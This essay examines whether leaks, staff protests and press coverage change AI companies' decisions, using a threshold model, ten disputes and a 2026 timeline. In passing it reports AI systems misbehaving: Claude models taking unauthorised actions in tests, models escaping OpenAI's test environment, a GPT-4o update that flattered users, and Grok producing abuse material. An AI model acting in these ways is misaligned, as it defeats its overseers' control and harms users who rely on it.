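Linsky relied heavily on what officials remembered. *Media Attention and Bureaucratic Responsiveness* (Erlich, Berliner and colleagues, 2021) instead examined what government agencies did when press attention to them suddenly rose. Mexican law lets people request information from federal agencies, and an online system records when each request arrives and when the agency answers. The study used roughly 500,000 requests to 22 ministries and agencies between 2005 and 2015.

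They then searched 153,336 articles from the newspaper *Reforma* for periods when coverage of an agency rose well above its usual level, after allowing for trends and seasons. They analysed 108 such periods, and two of the researchers read the articles to classify each one. To estimate the effect, they compared the number of answers an agency sent in a week of heavy coverage with the number it sent in other weeks and the number other agencies sent in the same week.

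Taken together, the bursts had no clear effect on the number of answers. That average hid large differences:

| What the coverage was about | Example | Change in weekly answers |
|---|---|---|
| A failure of government | Contaminated water at a dam | About a fifth more |
| Corruption | An electricity official accused of taking a yacht and a Ferrari as bribes | About a fifth fewer |
| Neutral or good news | A national tree-planting day | About a fifth fewer |

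Erlich and colleagues think that an agency accused of failure tries to repair its reputation by appearing open and competent. When the story concerns corruption, officials hold back because another document could damage their superiors, who can easily fire them. One official told the researchers that people in the office say "today's headline is tomorrow's information request." For good and neutral news, the researchers suggest that the events behind the coverage create extra work, so routine requests have to wait.

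A check included only requests filed before a burst of coverage began. Agencies again responded better during negative coverage and worse during other coverage. The contrast between failure and corruption was mostly in the same direction but weaker, and in some versions of the analysis it was not statistically significant.

Answering a letter faster is a much smaller concession than cancelling a policy, and the study did not examine whether any of the stories came from insiders. The events may also explain part of the change, since an agency dealing with contaminated water has reasons to communicate whether or not newspapers cover it. Still, the result suggests that the subject of a story affects how an organisation responds. A report that a model's safeguards failed may push a company to show that it is fixing them. If the report instead says that a named executive hid the failure, it may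 be just as true and more serious, but it gives the people around that executive a reason to release as little information as possible.

### A threshold model

A small model can show how publicity changes a decision without changing anyone's mind about the danger. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. The decision-maker goes ahead if

**B > C + pR − D**

where B is the benefit of going ahead and C is the expected harm that the decision-maker already counts. R is the reputational cost if people blame the decision-maker, and p is the chance that they will. D is the cost of seeming to give way to a leak. The model subtracts D because it is a cost of stopping, and so makes going ahead more attractive.

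Let B be 10, C be 6 and R be 8.

| Situation | p | D | C + pR − D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few outsiders are likely to find out | 0.1 | 0 | 6.8 | Go ahead |
| Blame is likely, and stopping costs no face | 0.9 | 0 | 13.2 | Stop |
| Blame is likely, but stopping looks like surrender to a leaker | 0.9 | 4 | 9.2 | Go ahead |

The executive's view of the danger, C, is 6 in both of the first two rows, so the whole difference between them comes from the chance of blame. With D at zero, the executive stops once p passes 0.5. The tester could have had the same effect without a reporter by convincing the executive that the expected harm was 9.5 instead of 6, because the right side would then have come to 10.3 even with p at 0.1.

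The third row shows the tester's problem. The leak has made blame much more likely, but it has also increased the losses from stopping. With D at 4, even certain blame would only make the two sides equal, at 10.

#### Why timing matters

The benefit of going ahead usually grows as a project nears completion, because less money remains to be spent. Suppose a release will bring in 14 and still needs work costing 4. Going ahead is then worth 10, so a right side of 13.2 stops it. Once the company has done the work, going ahead is worth 14, and the same story with the same chance of blame no longer stops it.

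The economist Jeffrey Harris describes a real case of this problem in a chapter of *Environmental Policy Making*. In the late 1970s, American car makers planned to convert a quarter of their light passenger cars to diesel, at a cost of billions of dollars. Laboratory tests suggested that diesel exhaust might cause cancer, but solid results from studies of people were about five years away. By then the companies might have spent so much that strict limits would be too expensive to impose, which gave them a reason to spend quickly. The EPA proposed emissions limits without waiting for the results. Buyers never wanted diesel cars in the numbers expected.

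A story can also come too early. If the executive will not decide for three months, public interest may fade and p may fall back before the decision. *Leakology* observed that leaks tend to appear around important decision points, as one would expect if leakers want to influence the decision. But if staff wait until the last moment, the executive may already have promised the release to customers and the board, which makes a retreat more embarrassing and raises D. A story published after the release can still lead to a withdrawal, but it cannot undo harm or blame that has already occurred.

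#### Why a threat can be enough

The executive reacts to the chance of blame, which can be high before anyone has called a reporter. Earlier disputes at the company may have reached the press, or several hundred employees may know about the failed test. If the executive puts p at 0.6, the right side is 10.8 and the executive stops the release. Because nothing has leaked, D is zero and the executive can present the delay as ordinary caution.

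The expectation has to be credible. A company can assume p is low if its staff have never spoken to outsiders or its test results are too obscure to interest anyone. The expectation also works better when nobody states it. If an employee tells the executive to delay or read about it in the newspaper, delaying would mean giving way to that employee, which brings D back into the calculation.

The effect of feared publicity on a decision is very hard to study when no story is published. Researchers have no article to count, and an executive who delayed a release for fear of publicity would probably give another reason. Linsky's cases and most histories of leaks begin with a published story, so they are likely to miss this kind of influence.

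#### Why a leak can backfire

Now suppose the executive already puts p at 0.6 and is about to stop the release. The tester does not know this and leaks. The chance of blame rises to 0.9, but D rises from 0 to 4, and the right side falls from 10.8 to 9.2. The executive then goes ahead with a release they would otherwise have stopped.

A leak pushes the executive towards stopping only if the extra expected blame is larger than D. Here the extra blame is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, which is less than 4, so the leak backfires. In the earlier example p rose from 0.1, so the extra blame was 6.4 and the leak helped, though not enough to make the executive stop. A leak is therefore most likely to backfire when the executive was already worried about exposure, because it adds little to that worry but much to the embarrassment of changing course.

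After a leak, an executive will probably be very reluctant to stop a release if they have defended the release in public, or think that backing down will teach other staff that leaking works. They will be less reluctant if they have another respectable reason to stop. An executive who would never yield to an anonymous employee may yield to a board member's request or a new test result. A leak that brings in a lawmaker or regulator can therefore work where the same leak alone would only irritate the executive.

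Leaks can go wrong in other ways too. *Leakology* warned that nobody can control a leak once it is public, that one leak often prompts another from the opposite side, and that leaks oversimplify. If a story exaggerates the danger, the company can truthfully deny it, and readers may then dismiss the accurate part as well. The article advised military officers who wanted fewer leaks, and it gave no data for these observations. Harris, who was writing about regulators and had no interest in reducing leaks, also noted that leaked drafts of expert reports could either trigger government action or stifle it, though he described his own method as essentially anecdotal.

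#### Neither stopping nor going ahead

The model leaves out that decision-makers often find an easier way to reduce blame. Suppose the executive announces a two-week safety review, which lowers the benefit of going ahead by 1, to 9, and cuts the chance of blame from 0.9 to 0.3. If D is zero, the right side is 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.4, which is less than 9, so the executive goes ahead after the review. This may be one reason why Linsky found that coverage changed the process more often than the substance. The tester still gains two weeks, and if her team finds something worse in that time, C goes up.

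## When outside attention has moved AI companies

In a podcast episode that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published on 3 November 2026, Wiblin called the record of outside pressure on AI companies "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" behind it. He included pressure from staff who object loudly or quit in public, journalists who dig out information, and experts and advocates who explain what a company did wrong. He credited both the companies' fear of losing staff and the many people inside them who want to do the right thing. Wiblin advocates this kind of pressure, so his claim needs checking against what companies did and did not change after particular disclosures.

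### What executives stand to lose

The clearest proof that employees can overrule the people in charge of an AI company is the November 2023 dispute at OpenAI, in which most staff took the less cautious side. After the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. He returned five days after he was fired, and most of the old board left. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that staff had money at stake, because a more commercial OpenAI would make their shares worth millions of dollars.

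Safety staff have had much less success with the same threat. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team on the risks of powerful models, left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products." Futurism reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team, and Platformer found that jobs at the company were still highly sought after. A chief executive can replace a handful of researchers and may find the next argument easier to win without them, but the company could not operate if several hundred engineers left at once. Safety staff therefore have the most leverage when colleagues on other teams agree with them, which is one reason to make a dispute public, because press reports also reach those colleagues.

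Outside critics sometimes try to get a company's employees to question its decisions. When a draft bill written by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that he was rushing the news out partly so that Anthropic employees could look into the bill and ask questions. Wiblin also appealed directly to people inside the company, and predicted that its policy team would probably see reason if employees kept up the pressure.

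Critics can also use a company's published promises against it. Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a rigorous federal one. The leaked draft would have overridden several of those laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* compared the draft with the company's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority ..." A promise like this makes going ahead more damaging to the company's reputation, but it also makes retreat less humiliating, because the executive can say that the company is returning to its stated policy. In the threshold model, R rises and D falls. The obvious defence is to promise less. Anthropic's revised safety policy of 2026 dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its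 own if it could not show that the risks were under control. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility.

Regulators and lawmakers can demand documents and impose penalties, so executives have to answer them even when staff and customers lose interest. But neither officials nor customers always push for caution. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in a $200 million contract, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who raise concerns. Yeni Şafak reports that the Trump administration barred the company from Pentagon contracts in February. The government was also the customer in this case, and it punished Anthropic for keeping a safeguard.

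Evidence about investors is limited. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 after repeatedly warning buyers that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model, and the shares rose 5 per cent that day. The shares had been volatile since the sale, so one day's trading proves little, but investors did not obviously treat a delay of some weeks as a disaster.

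### Ten cases compared

The table covers six disputes from 2018 to 2024 and four from 2025 and 2026. It includes a leak at Meta and one at Anthropic, though nobody has publicly identified the sources as safety staff.

| Case | What staff wanted | What became public | Company's response | How fast | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | An end to work on a Pentagon drone-video project | A protest letter with thousands of staff signatures | Decided not to renew the contract | About two months | Other military work |
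| Project Dragonfly, Google, 2018 | Answers about a censored search engine for China, or its cancellation | The project itself; a researcher's resignation | Ended the project | Confirmed within a year | Google did not rule out a later attempt |
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | To publish a paper on AI risks | Her removal; a letter with 7,000 signatures | Reorganised its AI ethics work | Under three months | She did not get her job back |
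| Exit terms, OpenAI, May 2024 | Freedom to criticise the company after leaving | The contract terms | Promised to drop them and release former staff | Days | Confidentiality agreements |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Anonymous reporting and a culture of open criticism | An open letter | OpenAI cited its hotline and welcomed debate | At once | Most of what the letter criticised |
| Copilot Designer, Microsoft, 2024 | Withdrawal of an image generator until it was safer | Violent and sexualised images; letters to officials | Updated some safety features | First changes within days | The product stayed available |
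| Shortened testing, OpenAI, April 2025 | More time for tests | Cuts from months to days | Defended its testing | No known reversal | The faster schedule |
| Chatbot rules, Meta, August 2025 | Not known | A 200-page internal rulebook | Removed passages about children | Before publication | Other parts of the rulebook |
| Exit terms, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Freedom to criticise the company after leaving | The clause; two resignations | Promised not to enforce it against leavers | Nine days | Existing contracts; military work |
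| Draft federal bill, Anthropic, October 2026 | Not known | The confidential text | Promised to rewrite the part on state laws | Two days | Court approval for blocking a model |

#### Two gagging clauses

OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 is the standard example of publicity working. The news site Vox revealed that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, in a non-disparagement agreement, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's shares and never would. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the terms, and the company promised to remove them from its standard paperwork and release former employees from them, according to a *New York Times* report republished by the Star-Advertiser as *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*. A second Vox article then showed that Altman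 and other executives had signed paperwork implying that they did know, Futurism reports.

This policy was unusually hard to defend and easy to give up. OpenAI said it had never used the threat, so it lost no money by withdrawing it, and no product depended on the clause. Keeping it would have meant explaining to every future recruit why a company that said it welcomed debate paid people to stay quiet. It is less clear whether the company fully kept its word. According to a LessWrong forum post, which AIWI cites, more than 500 former employees were under such terms and only five had publicly confirmed their release. The others may have been released without saying so.

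Google DeepMind's staff in Britain discovered a similar clause two years later. Andreas Kirsch had challenged it through a formal internal disclosure in September 2026 and says nothing changed. On 21 October, after leaving, he posted the clause, which he said forbade any criticism forever. The same day, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had also resigned, told the BBC about her own contract. Current employees checked theirs, and dozens joined an internal discussion. By 30 October an executive had told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

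A spokesperson said on 3 November that Google had "recently" removed the restriction on former employees from contracts for new hires, which leaves open whether it did so before or after the publicity. The concession did not extend to existing contracts. Staff quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* still wanted the clause removed from those contracts, because a clause that a court would never enforce can still frighten people who cannot afford to challenge it.

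Kirsch and Liguori had both resigned over a much larger issue, Google's work with the military. Liguori objected to a classified Pentagon deal and a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google replied that it checks public-sector contracts against its policies and principles, and nothing suggests that it dropped either one. They spoke about both issues on the same day, but got a partial concession on the contract clause and none on the military work. This is unusually close to a controlled comparison, although far more of their colleagues had a personal interest in the clause.

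#### Products and projects

Google had made bigger concessions on military work in 2018. It was supplying image-recognition technology to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to pull out, the letter reached the press in April, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published a set of AI principles that ruled out building weapons. Most of the people who signed were not safety staff, and their numbers probably mattered more than anyone's expertise. Google kept other military customers, and in February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge. Liguori and Kirsch were therefore protesting against a kind of work that earlier employees had seemed to stop.

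Most Google employees did not know about Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, until The Intercept exposed it in August 2018. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, spent about a month asking for an explanation inside the company and then resigned. AIWI credits his public campaign with contributing to the project's end, which Google confirmed in July 2019. The campaign was at most one of several causes. Members of Congress, human rights groups and other employees also opposed Dragonfly, and because it had not launched, Google had no users or revenue to lose by ending it.

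Microsoft conceded less in a case where the product was already on sale. Shane Jones, one of its engineers, found that the image generator Copilot Designer could produce violent and sexualised pictures. After failing to get it withdrawn, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate in early 2024. Microsoft soon began blocking some of the prompts he had complained about, and later updated other safety features. AIWI rightly counts this as a change by the company, but Microsoft never took the product off the market, as Jones had wanted.

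The news agency Reuters obtained a Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to AIWI, Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved it. Meta removed the passages on such conversations when Reuters asked about them, before the public had read anything, and the article published in August 2025 reported both the rules and the removal. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and a Senate inquiry began. The prospect of a story was enough to make Meta remove at least the worst passages. Reuters's questions gave the company time to announce a correction instead of defending the text, which no executive could have done in public.

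#### Where little or nothing changed

In April 2025, insiders told reporters that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. They also said that testers had sometimes examined an earlier version of a model than the one released, and that one six-month test had revealed dangerous abilities only after two months. AIWI's catalogue includes the case but doesn't mention OpenAI lengthening its tests as a result. OpenAI said its process had become more efficient. In the same month, it released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, despite its testers' doubts.

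This is the case most like the invented tester's. The insiders wanted more time before each release, and the company loses a week of sales and a week of its lead over competitors for every week of testing. The story also gave readers little specific to be angry about, because fewer days of testing means a higher chance of some future harm, whereas a rule about chatbots and children can be quoted in one line.

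In the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind called for an end to agreements that stopped them discussing risks, an anonymous way to report concerns, and a culture of open criticism. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important, and mentioned an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had already told Sam Altman in private that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo says Altman claimed to agree but not much changed.

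Platformer, generally sympathetic to insiders who warn of trouble, thought readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without a safety board's approval, which Microsoft disputed. Platformer also complained that such letters rarely explain what safe development would look like. The signatories could answer that confidentiality agreements prevented them from being specific, which was their main point. Either way, OpenAI could agree with them without cancelling or rewriting anything. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called for a change of culture across the industry when he resigned in October 2026. An executive can publicly accept that demand without doing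 anything outsiders could check.

Gebru's case is harder to classify. She studied AI ethics at Google, where her manager approved her paper on the risks of language models before more senior people blocked it. She lost her job in December 2020. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said the company had fired her. About 7,000 people signed a protest letter, and members of Congress wrote to the company. In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI work under a new head and dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru.

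AIWI lists the responsible AI unit among the results of speaking up. Platformer describes a pattern at several technology companies in which staff hired to prevent harm lose support, some go public, and the company dissolves their team in a reorganisation while announcing that safety is now everyone's job. It mentions Gebru's team as a variation on this pattern. A reorganisation after a scandal can mean that executives took the criticism seriously or that they got rid of the critics, and an outsider would need to know the new unit's budget and authority to tell which.

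#### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would have let the Commerce Department block an AI model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other agency could have suspended a model. Wiblin adds that a court order would have expired after 45 days, after which the government would have had to prove its whole case again. The bill would also have replaced state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

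According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico relied on three unnamed people with knowledge of the effort. Several congressional offices had the bill's text, so the person who leaked it may never have worked at Anthropic. The episode is evidence of how outside attention can affect an AI company, regardless of who started it.

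Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the evaluators who test models could certify themselves, and that the court would owe no deference to them or to the Commerce Department. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI also thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, attacked the draft because he feared it would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

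Anthropic first stood by the text. A spokesperson told Politico that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Two days later Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, posted a long statement, most of which appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He promised to revise the wording on state laws to better match the policy framework Anthropic had published in June. He also said the company would look again at the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, which it had copied from California law, and would consider how to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. He mostly defended the draft against the most serious objection, that the government would find it too hard to stop a dangerous model. He wrote that courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but not one so high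 that nobody ever used the power.

Cimino could easily give way on state laws because the company's June statement already pointed in that direction. But Anthropic had a strong interest in keeping the existing text on the power to block models, because the Trump administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that summer. By 22 October the company had not produced a final revised version. Wiblin thought in early November that its promised changes would still not let a state halt the training or release of a model. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei accepted in an exchange with Calvin that the draft was among several things Anthropic "could have handled better", but defended the company's overall record.

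On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for AI legislation that went further. He proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a federal law that set minimum requirements but let states be stricter, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Both proposals address complaints that critics had made about the leaked draft. People who believe in outside pressure could reasonably see this as a success, and it fits Wiblin's prediction about the policy team.

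But the politics had also changed in those six weeks. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders were calling for legislation. A company that expected a tougher law had reason to propose one even if its October draft had stayed secret. Cimino had also said in October that the company was still working out how to turn Amodei's newer ideas into policy. The promise to revise the wording, made within two days, is fairly good evidence that outside pressure had an effect, because Anthropic was defending the text until the criticism arrived. The larger shift in November is much weaker evidence. It is also only an outline in an essay, and Anthropic could still lobby for something milder.

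### The whistleblower catalogue

AIWI has compiled the most systematic collection of such cases. It reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22, six with named insiders and sixteen in which people spoke anonymously through journalists. AIWI reports that in all six named cases, the insider tried internal channels before going outside, and "some form of company-level change resulted." The table includes four of the six: Poulson, Gebru, Jones and Kokotajlo. The others are Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla.

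Six out of six cannot be read as a 100 per cent success rate. AIWI worked from news reports, congressional records, company documents and the insiders' published accounts. As with Washington leaks, complaints that changed nothing leave fewer of these records, so they are less likely to be catalogued.

The distortion can be large even when researchers choose their cases honestly. Suppose 200 insiders go public and 40 of them, or 20 per cent, bring about some change. If nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the 160 failures become famous enough to study, a researcher will find 36 successes and 16 failures. The apparent success rate will then be 36 out of 52, or 69 per cent, instead of 20.

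AIWI's totals allow an equally wide range. If the six named cases were the only ones among the 70 or more that changed a company, the rate would be below 9 per cent. The sixteen anonymous cases do not narrow the range much, because AIWI does not claim that each led to a change. One of them, the Meta rulebook, did lead to a change, but the reports on OpenAI's testing apparently did not. In a third, more than 30 current and former workers said that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. AIWI says that the company's safety team had raised the problem internally and that nobody acted on it.

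"Some form of company-level change" is also an easy standard to meet. It covers the cancellation of Dragonfly, an update to Copilot Designer's filters and the creation of a new unit at Google after Gebru's departure. A stricter test would be whether the insiders got what they asked for. Poulson has a good claim to have done so, Kokotajlo has a partial claim, and Jones and Gebru have none.

The causal claims also vary in strength. AIWI says in its introduction that Kokotajlo's case influenced several pieces of legislation, including SB 53, a California law that protects AI whistleblowers, but its summary of the case says the direct link is unknown. AIWI also credits Haugen's testimony with directly shaping the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Both were already in draft when she testified in late 2021, though she may well have helped to strengthen or pass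 them. AIWI acknowledges that it did not contact the companies, and that it invited every named insider to comment but some did not reply.

Few of the six were safety staff in the sense used here. Gebru studied the harms of AI systems for a living and Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, but Jones was an engineer who found a problem in a product he did not work on, and Krupski's case concerned cars. According to AIWI, Krupski's reports contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. He won both of his legal cases but received only about £10,000 and remains unemployed. Outside pressure may take only "modest effort" from the movement as a whole because a few individuals bear most of the burden.

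### Do small policies give way more easily?

If the threshold model is right, publicity should work best on policies that bring a company little benefit, look terrible when quoted and are very easy to reverse. It should work worst on release dates and strategy, where B, the benefit of going ahead, is large. Most of the ten cases fit this pattern. The five quickest concessions, each made within nine days, concerned two contract clauses, some paragraphs in a rulebook, a list of blocked prompts and the wording of a bill. Companies did not meet demands that would have meant losing substantial time or revenue, such as withdrawing Copilot Designer, restoring longer tests or giving up military contracts in 2026.

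Maven and Dragonfly fit this pattern less well. Military contracts and the Chinese search market were strategic matters, and Google gave up a valuable opportunity in each. But neither project was part of its main business at the time, and Google could still compete without them. A leading AI developer that delays its best model holds back its main product while rivals carry on. Staff pressure may also have differed, as thousands of Google's engineers joined the protest in 2018 and no public dispute over the length of OpenAI's tests has drawn nearly that many people.

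This reasoning risks being circular, because a policy can look easy to give up once a company has abandoned it. In April 2024, OpenAI's executives may have thought the non-disparagement terms were protecting them from very damaging criticism. Ten prominent cases cannot settle the question. A proper test would ask people to rate how hard each demand would be for the company to accept before they knew the outcome, and would include many disputes that never became famous.

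Clear evidence may also explain part of the pattern. The narrow policies were in writing, so a reporter could print them and the company could not plausibly deny them. A claim that testing is too short depends on expert judgement, and the company employs experts who will disagree. If clear evidence matters most, safety staff could do better on the large questions by documenting them well, for instance with a test result that contradicts a published commitment. Better documentation will help less if the company's decision depends mainly on how much it would have to give up.

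Small concessions can be valuable in themselves. A researcher who is free to criticise a former employer can take part in every later dispute, and a chatbot that no longer flirts with children is safer from then on. But a company can also use small concessions to end a bad week of coverage while giving up little, much like the two-week review in the threshold model. Wiblin's claim holds up reasonably well for policies of this kind, but the older cases give it almost no support for decisions about when to train and release models.

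A possible exception came in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and InfoCom. Amodei said the company wanted to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. He denied that a security incident was the cause. The delay followed Jacob Coxon's resignation and the Pacing the Frontier petition, but also the break-in at Hugging Face and an election.

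## Whether staff publicity caused the slowdown pledges of 2026

Anthropic's delay came after four months in which AI companies paused some of their work, held back a model and promised to slow down. Employees spoke out in unusual numbers over the same months, and the order of events gives a rough test of whether their publicity produced the pauses and the promises.

| Date in 2026 | Staff and outsiders | Companies |
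|---|---|---|
| June | | Anthropic argues for a slowdown that rivals agree on and outsiders can check |
| July | | OpenAI discloses the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 28 July | More than 1,000 employees publish Pacing the Frontier | OpenAI and Anthropic support the letter |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | METR reports on the break-in | |
| 28 August | | OpenAI starts training a more powerful model |
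| 31 August | | Anthropic describes its own pauses |
| 6 September | | OpenAI's chief scientist argues for slowing down |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic; two colleagues back him | |
| 10 September | Pamela Mishkin announces the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff | |
| 12 September | | Amodei publishes a plan to slow down; Altman agrees |
| 28 September | | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
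| 24 November | Axios publishes insiders' warnings | |
| 30 November | | Amodei proposes legislation and announces the training delay |

Both companies had paused some work before Coxon resigned, so his resignation cannot have caused those pauses. The other links are harder to judge, partly because the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed both staff and executives. If the same event leads employees to speak out and their employer to pause, the publicity and the pause will happen close together even if neither affects the other.

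### A letter that executives signed too

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of making their successors. They warned that progress might become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

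As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, came closest to making a demand of employers. He said in a personal comment that he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

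thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired this drafting, because people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come or agreeing about how bad the danger was. The same drafting makes the letter weak evidence that staff forced anything on their employers. Amodei signed it, as did several of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen. These are the people whom safety staff usually have to persuade. Supporting the letter also cost the companies very little, since its demand was addressed to the government.

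Anthropic had already published much of the argument. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it conceded in June that one company could pause more easily alone, but said this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories to agree on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it.

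The letter did show how far the worry had spread. On the evening it appeared, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. thezvi reproduces his figures:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

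LinkedIn is a rough guide to who works where, and more people signed later, but the total of about 4 per cent is still well below Jasmine Wang's guess of 8 to 10 per cent for the leading laboratories.

On the day the letter was published, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). He was discussing the models that had escaped OpenAI's test environment, and two of his most senior colleagues had signed the letter, so his remark could reflect the incident, the letter or both.

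The letter's clearest effect was on vocabulary. By September the companies had settled on "pacing", which Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) called a more anodyne term. In his essay, Amodei linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the letter's website. The shared word made it easier for rivals to agree in public and let executives support something milder than a pause.

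### Why the companies paused in August

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had taken similar steps after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios reported that the company paused some training and moved teams to other work until each team met security criteria.

Nolan wrote that both companies had paused training partly in response to growing concern, which had led to the July letter. This is the most direct claim by a reporter that staff pressure changed what the companies did, but she did not say what it was based on. In the same sentence, she also gave the other explanation, that the companies were investigating what their models had done.

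The incidents explain the pauses better than the letter does. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic, when they disclosed their incidents, both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. According to thezvi, Altman said around the time of the letter that OpenAI had already halted part of its work. That halt, at least, cannot have been a reaction to several weeks of publicity.

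The way OpenAI's pause ended also suggests that the company was responding to an accident rather than to the letter. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best one it had released. None of the international mechanisms that the signatories wanted existed by then. A company responding to an accident could reasonably resume work once it had fixed the fault, but that would not address the letter's concern about the speed of the whole industry.

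Staff may still have influenced the pauses in private. According to *The Irish Times*, nine people told the *New York Times* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met after the break-in to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too fast. The executives who signed the letter also knew about it before the public did, and could see how many of their staff were ready to sign such a statement. But there is no known example of an executive who refused to pause and then gave way.

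METR's report came eight days after OpenAI announced its pause, so it cannot explain that decision either. It may have mattered more in September, when Amodei cited it. OpenAI had invited METR in, so the report was an authorised disclosure, not staff going public without permission.

### What Coxon said, and what his colleagues confirmed

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train more capable AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was not one of the safety staff. He accused people at OpenAI of not properly absorbing what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the danger but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

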